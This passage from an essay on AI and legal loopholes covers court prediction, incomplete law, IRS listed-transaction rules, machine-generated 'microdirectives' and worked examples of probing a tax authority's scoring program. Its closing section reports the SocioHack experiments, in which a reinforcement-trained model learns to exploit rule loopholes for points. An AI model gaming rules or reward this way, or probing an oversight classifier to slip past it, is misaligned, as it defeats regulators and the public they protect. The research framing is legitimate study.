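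A planner may need only a few confident forecasts, because it can choose its deals. If the firm in the example could locate the limit exactly in one deal out of twenty, and knew nothing more about the rest, its average aggressiveness would rise only from 40 to 40.5. But it could have an AI draft hundreds of versions of a transaction and carry out only the one with the safest forecast. That forecast would probably be less reliable than the 95 to 97 per cent suggests, because the most favourable of hundreds of forecasts is more likely to be wrong in the firm's favour.

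### Recovering hidden contract terms

Contracts allow a cleaner test of prediction, because a researcher can hide a term and still know the right answer. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people and language models to predict the term from the rest of the contract. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and the models 88 per cent.

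The experiment responds to critics of Arbel and Hoffman's earlier proposal that courts use language models to interpret contracts. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that the models are not yet fit for judges to use, and that no experiment can show whether such a method gives correct results, because nobody has access to a true legal meaning to check them against. The experiment hides a contract term, so its results can be checked against the words the parties signed.

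The models used the wording of each contract as well as general knowledge of what contracts usually say. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract to favour different outcomes, the predictions changed with the text, and when they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular wording. The models were almost always right about commercially normal terms, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, which was still better than every group of people.

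Arbel and Hoffman think the method might extend to wills, treaties, patents and perhaps statutes. It carries over to legal standards only in part. A hidden contract term already exists and was written by the people who wrote the surrounding text, but nobody has yet written down what "reasonable" means for a new kind of transaction, and the judge who decides may never have considered anything like it. An actor searching for loopholes also tends to propose unusual arrangements, so the result for unusual terms is a better guide than the 88 per cent. Still, the experiment shows that an AI may be able to infer much more than a lawyer can from a standard's wording and legal context.

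Arbel and Hoffman also suggest "Choice of Model" clauses, in which the parties agree which AI model a court should consult if their contract has a gap. But a firm could ask that model the same question before signing, and adjust the draft until it got the answer it wanted. The problem would be worse if courts let a known model apply public standards, since any firm could then test its case on the model in private as often as it liked.

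### How courts and lawmakers might respond

Forecasts are useful only while courts keep deciding in much the same way. If the judges who never penalise anyone below 72 on a dry road find that drivers with good forecasts all drive at 71, they may start penalising at 70. A program trained on past decisions would miss the change until some drivers had lost their cases.

Stiglitz counts this kind of drift among the main obstacles to prediction. One example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. A program trained on the Supreme Court's earlier decisions would probably have predicted that the challengers would lose.

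However, courts can revise the law only when someone brings them a case. Stiglitz warns that accurate forecasts will lead parties to settle, leaving judges fewer opportunities to make such revisions. A searching actor could exploit this by settling whenever it expected a ruling to change the law to its disadvantage.

Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, predicts that the law will swing endlessly between precise rules and balancing tests, in which judges weigh many factors. In this theory, the form of the law affects how people behave and which disputes they litigate, and those disputes change the law in turn. The swings would make long-term forecasts harder, but they would also make the law harder to follow for people who only want to comply.

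Courts can also withhold the data that forecasters need. Stiglitz suggests that they could wait longer to announce which judges will hear a case, publish unsigned opinions, or suppress dissents, as the European Court of Justice already does. The federal appeals court in Washington, however, now names its judges earlier, partly to encourage settlement. Withholding data might work at the Supreme Court, where a forecaster can study nine justices closely. It would probably achieve less in ordinary civil litigation, where Lera and colleagues found that information about judges added little to the program's predictions once it had the record and similar cases.

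The surest defence would be a limit that is actually random. If a court drew the limit by lot each time, no AI could predict it, and the firm facing a penalty of 30 would go back to 40. But two firms that did the same thing could get opposite judgments, and the court couldn't give the loser a reason for the difference. Random audits don't have this defect, but they don't hide the limit. A firm that knew the limit could go right up to it and have nothing to fear from an audit.

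Lawmakers can preserve a milder kind of uncertainty by leaving a standard vague and declining to explain it. Some tax scholars have argued that taxpayers who are unsure of the law will report more tax. Osofsky (2011), in *The Case Against Strategic Tax Law Uncertainty*, replies that the policy could distort what taxpayers report and lower revenue, because basic features of the tax compliance system make the theory hard to put into practice. The invented example shows one way this could happen, since a firm that doesn't know the limit ignores it altogether when the expected penalty is only 10.

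*When the IRS Prefers Not to*, a law review article on US tax, examines the use of official warnings instead of new regulations against certain derivative deals. It acknowledges that leaving the law unclear can discourage aggressive deals for a while. But it argues that clear lines are still better, even though they almost always invite new tax planning, because uncertainty is unfair to legitimate planners and officials often fail to pursue the worst abuses.

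Uncertainty also costs firms money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarizes a model in which greater uncertainty harms firms if officials are more likely to act against larger deviations from the law. The full paper, by Baker and Raskolnikov, explains that uncertainty makes a regulator more likely to object, while a firm gains nothing when its conduct turns out to be far safer than the law required. Well-advised corporations may therefore accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear. Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* reports a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in which three-quarters of executives said they would accept higher taxes in return for more guidance on complying with an international framework against tax havens.

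Firms' willingness to give something up for clarity gives governments some bargaining power, since they can offer a clear rule in return for a stricter one. A firm that can forecast court decisions has less reason to accept, because it already has much of that certainty. Deliberate vagueness would then mostly restrain firms without good forecasts. With a penalty of 30, those firms would still stop at 40, while a competitor that could predict the limit would average 50.

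## Incomplete law and lawmaking by regulators

Rules and standards both leave some cases for someone to decide later. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor and the economist Chenggang Xu built a theory around this problem in *Incomplete law* (2003). They call a law complete if it specifies every potentially harmful act so clearly that a court only has to establish the facts. They argue that no general law can be complete, because it has to apply to many people for a long time and its drafters can't foresee every case.

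A standard is usually incomplete because it names a harmful outcome, such as damage to property, without listing the acts that cause it. A rule usually lists specific acts and is incomplete because it misses some. German law, for example, defined theft as taking an asset that belonged to someone else. In the late nineteenth century some people connected their homes to the electricity lines without paying, and the German Supreme Court acquitted them. It held that electricity was not an asset in the legal sense, and that judges could not create crimes by analogy. The legislature added a new offence in 1900.

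Pistor and Xu use the term "residual lawmaking power" for the power to interpret a law, adapt it to new circumstances and extend it to new cases. In the German electricity case, the legislature kept this power. English and American courts used more of it by treating electricity as something a person could steal.

### When a regulator should act first

Courts can use the leftover lawmaking power only when someone brings a case, usually after the harm. Judges who went looking for cases would no longer be impartial. A regulator, as Pistor and Xu define it, can change its rules continually and enforce them on its own initiative. It can decide who enters a market, open investigations and stop conduct before it causes harm. Pistor and Xu compare a regulator to a police officer who stops a driver for steering oddly, even though the car is within the speed limit.

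Regulators are expensive, so Pistor and Xu prefer them to courts only when two conditions are met. The expected harm must be large and fall on many people outside the transaction. It must also be possible to standardise the harmful conduct, which means describing the types of act that usually cause the harm. Fraud in the sale of shares meets both conditions. A company director's disloyalty to shareholders usually meets neither, because it takes too many forms to describe and mostly harms the shareholders of one company. Legislatures have therefore left directors' duties largely to the courts.

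In *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (2010), the American judge Richard Posner gives another reason to act before a disaster. Whoever causes a disaster can rarely pay for all the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters too little. Regulators therefore test new drugs before millions of people take them, while courts deal with a doctor's mistake after it has injured one patient. But Posner adds that regulating in advance is often overinclusive, meaning that it also forbids some harmless conduct, as a speed limit does.

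The hardest case for the theory is conduct that causes large harm but that nobody can yet describe. Pistor and Xu suggest letting the regulator extend its control as evidence accumulates. US securities law does this by letting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, make and amend whatever rules are necessary to carry out the statute.

### Evidence from financial markets

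Pistor and Xu test the theory on the history of share offerings. In England, a company that sold shares to the public had to publish a prospectus describing the business. In 1867 a court considered a prospectus that had left out a contract burdening the company with a huge liability. The court held no one liable for the omission, because the statute did not require companies to disclose contracts. Parliament then required every prospectus to give the date of each contract and the names of the parties. Investors got long lists of contracts with no information about their contents.

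In 1873 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that directors who issued a false prospectus were not liable to people who bought shares on the market rather than from the company. A father and son promoting a gold mine later sent out a prospectus with false figures, waited a few weeks, and planted a newspaper report of a rich discovery. A reader who had kept the prospectus bought shares on the market and lost money. A court held the promoters liable by treating the prospectus and the newspaper report as a single scheme, but it could do so only after the loss.

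Stock exchanges began to fill the gap. From 1853 the New York exchange required companies to disclose their finances, and the US created a federal regulator in the 1930s. The London exchange tightened its requirements in the 1930s, after a wave of share frauds and under threat of state regulation. In Germany the upper house of parliament wrote the listing requirements, which companies could avoid by selling shares outside the exchanges. Germany had no federal securities regulator until 1994, and Pistor and Xu argue that the delay held back its stock market.

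Courts and legislatures fell behind the market in all three countries, despite their different politics. This supports the claim that fast-changing markets create a demand for regulators, but it is weaker evidence that regulators then succeed. Pistor and Xu chose the countries and the field, and other causes, such as wars and the dominance of banks, could explain Germany's small stock market. In their own account, Britain's trade department could investigate companies on its own initiative from 1948, but it hardly used its powers and generally waited until a suspected fraud had done damage.

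### When every scheme is new

An actor able to search the whole law makes the first condition easier to meet, because a new scheme can do a lot of harm before a court hears of it. Suppose 100 more taxpayers adopt a scheme each month, and each costs the public 1 unit a month. The total loss is 2,100 after six months and 66,600 after three years, so a regulator that stops the scheme after six months prevents most of the harm that would occur if a court took three years. If AI advisers spread the scheme ten times as fast, the loss passes 2,100 during the second month.

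The government can recover some of this money if a court later rules that the scheme never worked. If the scheme complied with the law, the money is lost unless the legislature closes the gap retroactively.

The second condition becomes harder to meet. If 500 firms buy the same scheme from one adviser, the regulator can describe it once and deal with all 500 cases. If an AI designs a different scheme for each firm, each description covers only one case, and the firm may have switched to another scheme before the regulator finishes writing it. Tax avoidance would then be too varied to describe, like directors' disloyalty, but would still do large-scale harm.

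Regulators could respond by describing what schemes achieve instead of the steps they involve. A tax scheme has to produce a tax saving, however original its design. US regulations already require companies to report certain tax losses of $10 million or more in a year, whatever kind of transaction produced them. Standardisation is therefore still possible when every scheme is new. However, a description based on results also covers ordinary business losses, and a firm can avoid reporting by keeping each loss just below $10 million.

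### The American lists of abusive transactions

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long tried to act early by publishing lists of suspect tax transactions. Since 2004 it has been able to penalise taxpayers who take part in a "listed transaction" without reporting it. The reporting duty also covers transactions that are "substantially similar" to a listed one, so a small change in the paperwork does not remove it. Listing a transaction does not in itself deny anyone a tax benefit.

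A dispute over one of these lists involved Mann Construction, a Michigan building firm with two owners. From 2013 to 2017 the firm ran an employee-benefit trust that paid for life insurance benefiting the owners. The insurance also served as an investment account, and the firm deducted the payments from its taxable income. The IRS had listed such arrangements in a 2007 notice, issued without first inviting public comment. Neither the firm nor its owners reported the trust. In 2019 the IRS imposed penalties of $10,000 on the firm and $8,642 and $7,794 on the owners, who sued for refunds.

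Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments before it makes a rule with the force of law, but not when it merely explains what existing law means. The IRS argued that its notice only interpreted the words "tax avoidance transaction". In March 2022 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument (Tax Notes, *Sixth Circuit Holds IRS Didn't Comply With APA in Issuing Notice*, 2022). The court held that the IRS should have asked for comments because the notice created a new duty, with fines and criminal penalties for anyone who ignored it.

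The government also argued that the IRS needed to move quickly. An IRS official had told a Senate committee in 2002 that the agency sometimes had to issue guidance before a scheme appeared on tax returns. The judges replied that only Congress could exempt the IRS from the procedure, and had to do so expressly.

The tax lawyer John Townsend criticised the decision in *Sixth Circuit Invalidates Notice Identifying Listed Transaction* (2022), a post on the blog Federal Tax Procedure. Townsend argued that a prompt warning is valuable because it slows down "raids on the Treasury", and that a comment period destroys this value. Townsend expected the Treasury to get around the decision by issuing regulations that took effect at once, under an exception for "good cause".

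The IRS refunded the penalties and promised not to apply the notice within the Sixth Circuit. A district judge then annulled the notice nationwide, but the appeals court overturned that order in November 2023. According to the opinion in Justia's *Mann Construction, Inc. v. United States* (2023), the taxpayers had already received everything they could ask for, and an agency may keep enforcing a rule outside the region of a court that has rejected it. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that the Trump administration has since asked the Supreme Court whether judges may ever annul agency rules for everyone.

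Winning on that point would not have saved the lists. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the Sixth. Holland & Knight's *Tax Court as to Listed Transaction IRS Must Adhere to APA* (2024) reports that the IRS appeared to accept the result and began listing transactions through proposed regulations.

The case of micro-captives shows how long this can take. A micro-captive is a small insurance company that a business sets up to insure itself. In 2025 a micro-captive could exclude up to $2.85 million in premiums from its taxable income, and some businesses have used this exclusion to avoid tax while insuring very little. The IRS put captive insurers on its annual list of tax scams in 2015, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *District court upholds final microcaptive reporting regulations*, and in 2016 issued a notice requiring disclosure. A court in Tennessee struck down the notice in 2022.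 The IRS proposed a formal regulation in April 2023 and issued the final version in January 2025.

The same court upheld the regulation in March 2026. CIC Services, the firm that had challenged it, appealed to the Sixth Circuit (Recamara, 2026, *IRS microcaptive rule faces renewed legal challenge in 6th Circuit*). Other businesses have appealed to the Fifth Circuit over the same regulation (Law360, 2026, *Appeal Filed After Lower Court Upholds IRS 'Transactions Of Interest' Rule*).

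Much of the delay came from the IRS's attempt to skip the procedure, but the procedure itself took 21 months for one type of scheme. The regulation also depends partly on numerical thresholds, including those for the share of the insurer that the insured business owns and the ratio of claims to premiums. An actor looking for loopholes could spend those 21 months designing an insurer that falls just outside the thresholds.

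### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Regulators can also fill gaps by interpreting a statute broadly. For forty years US courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. An actor that can predict how judges read statutes therefore has less to fear from a regulator's broader reading.

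*Loper Bright* does not remove powers that Congress has clearly given to an agency. Congress told the Treasury to identify transactions that people might use to avoid tax, so the decision probably threatens the lists less than it threatens new readings of the tax code. When the Tennessee court upheld the micro-captive regulation, it relied on the fact that the regulation only required reports and left the tax benefit alone, according to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. District Court Upholds IRS Rule on Captive Insurance* (2026). Officials also cannot use *Loper Bright* to ignore regulations they dislike. Law360's *Virgin Islands Tax Agency Can't Ignore Treasury, Judge Says* describes a ruling that the islands' tax collectors could not override a Treasury regulation exempting residents from a federal tax.

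### Making advisers report their schemes

A regulator can act early only if it learns of schemes that users would rather keep secret. Since 2004 the United Kingdom has required promoters of certain tax schemes to report them to the tax authority, usually within five days of offering them to clients. The authority gives each scheme a number, which clients must put on their tax returns. A 2018 European Union directive requires advisers to report certain cross-border arrangements within 30 days, and member states share the reports. Officials can therefore learn about a scheme before anyone claims the tax benefit.

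Both systems identify schemes by "hallmarks", some of which describe how advisers sell a scheme. EU hallmarks include standardised documents and a fee that depends on the tax saved. A scheme that a firm's own AI designs for that firm alone may have neither. If no adviser is involved, the EU directive makes the taxpayer report the arrangement, but only if it has a hallmark. Hallmarks that describe what an arrangement does, such as converting income into a type taxed at a lower rate, will probably stay useful for longer. But they may cover so many ordinary transactions that officials struggle to find the important reports without AI to sort them.

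### Abuse of discretion and legal challenge

A regulator with broad discretion can use it to favour some firms and harass others. Pistor and Xu leave this problem out of their theory by assuming that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to maximise social welfare, though they acknowledge that a body that both makes and enforces law strains the separation of powers. In later work on financial crises, Pistor gives power a larger role, arguing that governments tend to suspend the full force of the law when the financial system's survival is at stake.

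Legal checks on discretion also give a well-resourced actor ways to delay the regulator. Steptoe's *Sixth Circuit Invalidates IRS Notice for Violation of Administrative Procedure Act* notes that the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a Treasury regulation because the agency had failed to address significant public comments. An actor with capable AI could submit hundreds of plausible objections to a proposed regulation, then sue over any the agency failed to answer.

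Pistor and Xu reply that abolishing regulators in order to prevent favouritism would bring back the weak enforcement that led governments to create them. They also cite James Landis, an early chairman of the SEC, who pointed out that regulators work in a narrow field and must support their orders with facts and answer to the courts.

That reply is more convincing for some powers than for others. If officials wrongly require a taxpayer to report a transaction, the taxpayer loses time and money on paperwork but keeps the tax benefit, whereas wrongly banning the transaction may cause a much larger loss. Congress could therefore let the IRS impose reporting duties at once and take comments afterwards, while keeping the slower procedure for bans. The Sixth Circuit's decision allows this if Congress makes the exemption explicit. The IRS might then learn of a new scheme within weeks, but if the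 scheme complied with the tax code, only Congress could make later users pay the tax.

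## Laws turned into individual commands by machine

The IRS needed 21 months to write a regulation for one type of captive insurer. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted that machines would take over most of this work. A legislature would state only a goal. A machine would predict which conduct best serves the goal in every possible situation and turn the predictions into a vast catalogue of simple commands. When a person faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the command for that situation. Casey and Niblett call this command a microdirective.

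One of their examples is traffic speed. The legislature asks the machine to balance safety against travel time. The machine works out a speed limit from the conditions and the driver's experience, and shows it on the dashboard. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020) quotes their figure of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. If the rain stops, the limit can rise at once without any change to the law.

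The number of commands grows quickly as a program considers more factors. Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, imagines a program that sets speed limits by the hour of the day, three kinds of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving record. These combinations require 1,080 speed limits, far more than any legislature would write.

Casey and Niblett expect microdirectives to combine the benefits of rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. Rules are expensive to draft, fit unusual cases badly and are slow to change, while standards bring uncertainty, lawyers' fees and inconsistent judgments. With a microdirective, the driver in the rain knows the limit before acting, as under a rule, and the limit suits the conditions, as under a standard. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) applies the idea to private agreements, where prediction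 technology would reduce the cost of drafting, communication technology the cost of performance, and monitoring technology the cost of enforcement.

In the invented figures for Kaplow's comparison, a rule cost 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, and a standard cost 10 to write and 4 to apply. A microdirective would cost 10 to write, because the legislature states only a goal, and 1 to apply. If the machine costs another 50, the total for n cases is 60 + n. This is always less than the total for the rule, and less than the total for the standard when there are 17 or more cases. The calculation assumes nobody tries to get around the commands.

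### Dynamic rules, personalised law and the legal singularity

Other scholars have proposed both milder and more ambitious versions. McGinnis and Wasick (2015), in *Law's Algorithm*, recommend "dynamic rules", which specify in advance how they will change automatically when some measured fact changes. Their example, which Eliot quotes, is a 1981 US statute that tied income tax brackets to inflation. Before then, inflation pushed people into higher brackets even when their income bought no more.

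McGinnis also expects computers to make standards easier to follow. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. According to McGinnis's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* in Law & Liberty, the change caused a lot of litigation, and the state's supreme court struck the law down because it didn't tell drivers clearly enough what they had to do. McGinnis suggests that an app could predict the speed a court would accept for the road, the weather and the time of day, which would give drivers clear notice and let the legislature keep the standard.

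Courts usually judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat would personalise this standard by asking what the "reasonable you" would have done. As Robinson explains, a young driver with quick reactions might then be allowed to drive faster than an elderly one, because the two would create the same risk at different speeds.

In *The Legal Singularity* (2023), the most ambitious version of this idea, Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a legal order in which practically every legal question has an immediate and just answer. As evidence that this is feasible, they cite programs that predict with more than 90 per cent accuracy how US federal courts will apply the economic-substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions that change little apart from the tax. A firm could use the same programs to find out how little substance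 a transaction needs to keep its tax benefits.

In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a Cambridge working paper published in June, Markou (2026) criticises the book at length. Markou argues that such a system would shift discretion from judges to the people who choose the data, thresholds and exceptions. They make these choices during procurement and in dealings with vendors, where Markou expects access to be even less equal than access to the courts.

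Markou also argues that machine learning can model how courts correct past errors, but not how they stretch legal concepts to cover new kinds of facts. That criticism applies to programs that find statistical patterns in old cases, but less to current language models, which can read a new judgment and apply it to the next question. The argument about discretion holds for any technology, because someone always has to choose the threshold, and a firm that expects to lose in court could lobby for a different one.

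Existing practice is much more modest. In an approach called Rules as Code, drafters write legislation in a form that computers can use. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, found no settled agreement on what the approach is or should be.

### Gaps in the goal and false inputs

Microdirectives still depend on people to choose the goal, and a badly chosen goal creates a loophole in every command. If the legislature asks only for the fewest possible accidents, the best speed limit is zero. If it asks for road deaths below a certain number, the machine may allow speeds that injure many people but kill few. The legislature has to list everything it cares about and say how much each counts.

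Turning laws into individual commands is harder for tax than for traffic. A machine programmed to maximise revenue would deny reliefs that the legislature deliberately granted for pensions or research. The legislature could instruct it to block only plans that "abuse" a relief, but that instruction is a standard, which the machine has to interpret. Eliot reports that some scholars expect microdirectives to replace rules and standards entirely, while others expect lawmakers to keep writing standards from which machines derive the commands. The tax example gives more support to the second view.

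With a central machine, a patch could take effect overnight, because every command would change once the legislature changed the goal. But frequent changes are risky for people who invested under the old commands. Casey and Niblett admit this in a passage that Robinson quotes, and reply that the machine could take such losses into account.

False inputs are a separate problem. Robinson sets it aside by assuming that an accurate program would allow for people who change their behaviour to trick it, but an actor searching for loopholes would change its behaviour in just this way. *The Automated State* (Engstrom 2024) lists gaming among the concerns that earlier technologies raised and that government use of AI intensifies.

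Some car insurers already adjust premiums with a device that records how fast, how far and when a customer drives. Casey and Niblett treat these policies as a primitive form of self-driving contract. A customer can earn a discount by driving more carefully, as the insurer wants, or by lending the car to a careful relative while the device is recording, which doesn't make the customer a safer driver.

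Facts that are only correlated with good conduct are even easier to fake. Robinson mentions a finding that people who buy birdseed tend to be good credit risks. If a law relied on this finding, bad credit risks would buy birdseed too.

Microdirectives will probably work much better for traffic than for tax. A traffic program would use facts such as rain, which drivers can't change and the state can measure independently. But a firm supplies most of the facts a tax program would use, including the contracts, the valuations and the stated reasons for a deal.

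### Probing the program

People can use a program that tells them what the law requires to find ways around it, if they can ask it often enough. Suppose a tax authority's program scores every proposed plan from 0 to 1, with higher scores for plans that look more like avoidance, and approves any plan that scores below 0.5. A firm has a plan that would save 10 million in tax but scores 0.81. Its AI suggests 20 changes to the paperwork that would leave the tax saving intact, such as a new valuation or minutes that give a business reason. Eight of the changes would each lower the score by 0.04 and the other twelve would each raise it by 0.04, but the firm doesn't know which are which.

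If the program reveals its scores, the firm submits the original plan and then 20 versions with one change each. After these 21 queries, it knows which eight changes help. It makes all eight, and the plan scores 0.49.

If the program answers only yes or no, the firm learns nothing from testing single changes, because the program rejects a plan at 0.77 just as it rejects one at 0.81. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of changes would pass, and the firm would need about half a million queries on average to find it. A human adviser would give up, but an AI with unlimited free queries could keep trying.

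The program may be quite accurate for ordinary plans and still fail on the firm's plan. Perhaps half of the ordinary plans that score 0.49 are harmless, but the firm's plan has the same purpose as when it scored 0.81, and the firm made its changes only to lower the score.

The authority could limit each taxpayer to ten queries. Even with visible scores, the firm could then test only nine changes. Three or four of them would probably help, which would leave the plan at about 0.67. But three subsidiaries would have 30 queries between them, and an adviser could pool the queries of many clients. The limit would be a greater obstacle to a small business with an honest plan that it describes badly the first few times.

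Another defence, which the inventors of the microdirective have suggested for areas such as tax, is to keep the result secret until the taxpayer has acted. The government would still fix the program in advance, as it would a rule, but honest taxpayers would lose the certainty that was supposed to make microdirectives better than standards. The inventors accept this loss only where evasion is a bigger problem than uncertainty.

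Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. If 21 subsidiaries file slightly different versions of a plan in the same year, and their assessments show the scores, the firm learns as much as it would from 21 queries. Unlike free queries, though, these filings require the firm to carry out real transactions and pay tax on the ones that fail.

Uncertainty can help a state that lacks the resources to enforce its laws. According to *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards* (Almendares and Gilbert, 2021), people can tell fairly easily when a state fails to enforce a rule, and they may then break it to some extent with impunity. It is harder to tell when a state fails to enforce a standard, so some people may go on complying. Failure to enforce microdirectives would probably be the easiest to notice. For example, a driver who does 60 under a limit of 51.2 and is never penalized knows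 exactly how far over the limit the state let them go.

The authority could also let the program answer freely and have officials or a court review approved plans later. Suppose they review 5 per cent of plans at random and recover the tax if a plan is abusive. The firm then has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its 10 million, so the plan remains profitable on average unless the firm also faces a penalty that exceeds 190 million, or 19 times the tax saved.

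Reviewers would do better to use the record of queries. If they reviewed half of the plans whose owners had tried more than ten versions, any penalty larger than the tax saved would be enough to deter them. The record could also help a court apply a purpose test, because a firm would struggle to give a business reason for 21 versions that differ only in their paperwork. However, a firm could train its own, less accurate copy of the program on published decisions and test plans on it without leaving a record with the authority.

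Taxpayers can't fully rely on an approval that can be reviewed later. The machine gives them a command, but a court may overturn it under a standard. This arrangement is close to Weisbach's combination of rules and an anti-abuse backstop. Microdirectives might replace many of those rules, but probably not the backstop.

### Publicity, equality and reasons

Microdirectives may also conflict with the rule of law, even when nobody is looking for loopholes. People normally expect to be able to read the law, to live under the same law as everyone else, and to hear reasons when a decision goes against them.

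Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, argue that nobody could read or understand a law made up of countless individual commands, or "microdirectives", or make sure that courts applied it equally. They regard automated copyright notices as an existing example. Bots search the internet for copied material and send notices telling the recipient to remove it or prove that it doesn't infringe. Penney and Schneier also warn that people may be unable to challenge the software. Breathalyser companies have often refused to give their source code to defendants, and the few courts that ordered them to usually did so only after years of litigation.

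Defenders of microdirectives reply that people need to know only the command that applies to them. Drivers can obey a smart traffic light without understanding the program that controls it, but that doesn't help a driver who wants to prove that the light was wrong.

Robinson worries that personalised commands could undermine equality before the law and restrict people's freedom because of past choices that may be irrelevant. Existing law also distinguishes between people, for example by setting special duties for company directors, so Robinson considers the difference between it and personalised commands one of degree.

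General laws also offer some protection against loopholes. A lobbyist who wants a favour in a general law usually has to win it for everyone in the same position, which makes it expensive and easy to notice. A small change to one number in a program could benefit a single firm, and few people would know. Casey and Niblett argue that the central legal challenge for self-driving contracts is choosing and regulating whoever supplies the program. Those decisions would matter at least as much for public law.

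Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, insists that a responsible person must explain a legal decision in ordinary language. Otherwise, automation just shifts responsibility from judges and officials to programmers. Pasquale does not object to a chatbot that helps people get fishing licences, but sees greater danger in automating more complex matters.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of several real cases Markou cites, is an example of that danger. The government used a program that spread people's annual income evenly across the year to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. Someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight throughout. The program could then issue a demand for repayment of benefits the person had properly claimed while out of work.

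According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie respond by accusing such critics of defending a complexity that makes judges and lawyers an elite. They argue that computational law relies on established rules and facts, just as traditional legal reasoning does, and that traditional reasoning already produces predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Other defenders add that a judge's written opinion may only justify a decision the judge reached for different reasons, whereas officials can audit a program's results.

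A program that gives reasons is also easier to probe. If it refuses a lease because the term is 99 years, and says so, the firm will ask about 98. Firms can learn the same kind of thing from a judge's reasons, but much more slowly, and the next judge can apply those reasons to a 98-year lease. A tax authority may therefore have to choose between fully explaining refusals to honest taxpayers and limiting what it reveals to actors looking for loopholes.

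Kolt warns that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralised, more brittle and easier to manipulate, although their ability to gather information and enforce the law could also strengthen legal institutions. One judge's mistake in applying a standard affects few people unless other judges follow it, but when one program applies the law to everyone, every firm can exploit a mistake as soon as it becomes known. Once the authority discovers the mistake, it can correct the program for everyone just as quickly.

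## Experiments in which AI models look for loopholes

Several groups of researchers have tested how well language models find legal loopholes, using simulated regulations, known tax schemes and real statutes with a flaw added. The best scores range from 10 per cent to just over 60 per cent, partly because the researchers differ on what counts as finding one.

### Rediscovering loopholes that lawmakers have closed

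*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* presents the largest of these experiments, a set of 72 simulated rule systems called SocioHack. Thirty-two of them come from real rules with known loopholes, in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. The researchers removed the patches that later closed these loopholes and kept them hidden, to test whether a model would find the loopholes. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

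The model receives the rules, its role and a scoring scheme. In the social media system, for example, it gains 1 point per thousand views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends its account. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. It writes a plan in ordinary language, and a second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, identifies the plan's actions, their consequences and the points they earn. Reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, then adjusts the first model. After each round, the simulation adds a patch to the rules for every successful loophole, and later plans that break a patch earn nothing. The main experiment gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, ten rounds of six plans for each rule system.

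The researchers measured recall and precision. Recall is the share of real patches that closed a gap used in at least one of the model's plans, and it averaged 61.25 per cent across the 32 historical systems. Precision is the share of the model's plans that used a gap a real patch had closed, and it was 90.85 per cent. For example, suppose regulators had patched a regulation ten times and the model produced 20 plans. If 18 of those plans used gaps that six of the patches had closed, recall would be 60 per cent and precision 90 per cent.

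High precision means that nine in ten of the plans resemble loopholes that regulators once thought worth closing, not that nine in ten would work. A plan that used a real but still unpatched loophole would lower the score. About 13 per cent of the model's distinct plans matched no patch, and an expert would have to check them to tell how many were new loopholes and how many were nonsense.

When asked for 60 plans, the untrained model matched 53.75 per cent of the patches. Four other open models, all fully trained, matched between 46 and 52 per cent. A firm could therefore get most of the benefit of training by asking an ordinary model the same question many times.

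One of the historical systems simulates the Hatch-Waxman Act, the US law on generic drugs. A company with a drug patent can sue the maker of a cheaper generic version, which delays approval of the generic for 30 months. Some companies obtained several of these delays for one product, until Congress limited them to one in 2003. Others paid generic makers to stay off the market, and in 2013 the Supreme Court held that such payments could violate antitrust law. The simulation's patches against the model's plans came in the same order. Later patches limited how far a company could prolong its protection with slightly altered versions of a drug. Congress has considered bills with such limits but has not enacted them.

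The matching order is weaker evidence than it seems, because Qwen3 learned from text written long after 2013 and had probably read about both tactics. It could remember a patch that had been removed from the rules. Memory can't be the whole explanation, since the trained model also matched 52 per cent of the hidden patches in the invented worlds, and 60 plans from the untrained model matched 61 per cent. But these worlds were probably easier, because another AI model had written each of them around a loophole that someone was meant to find.

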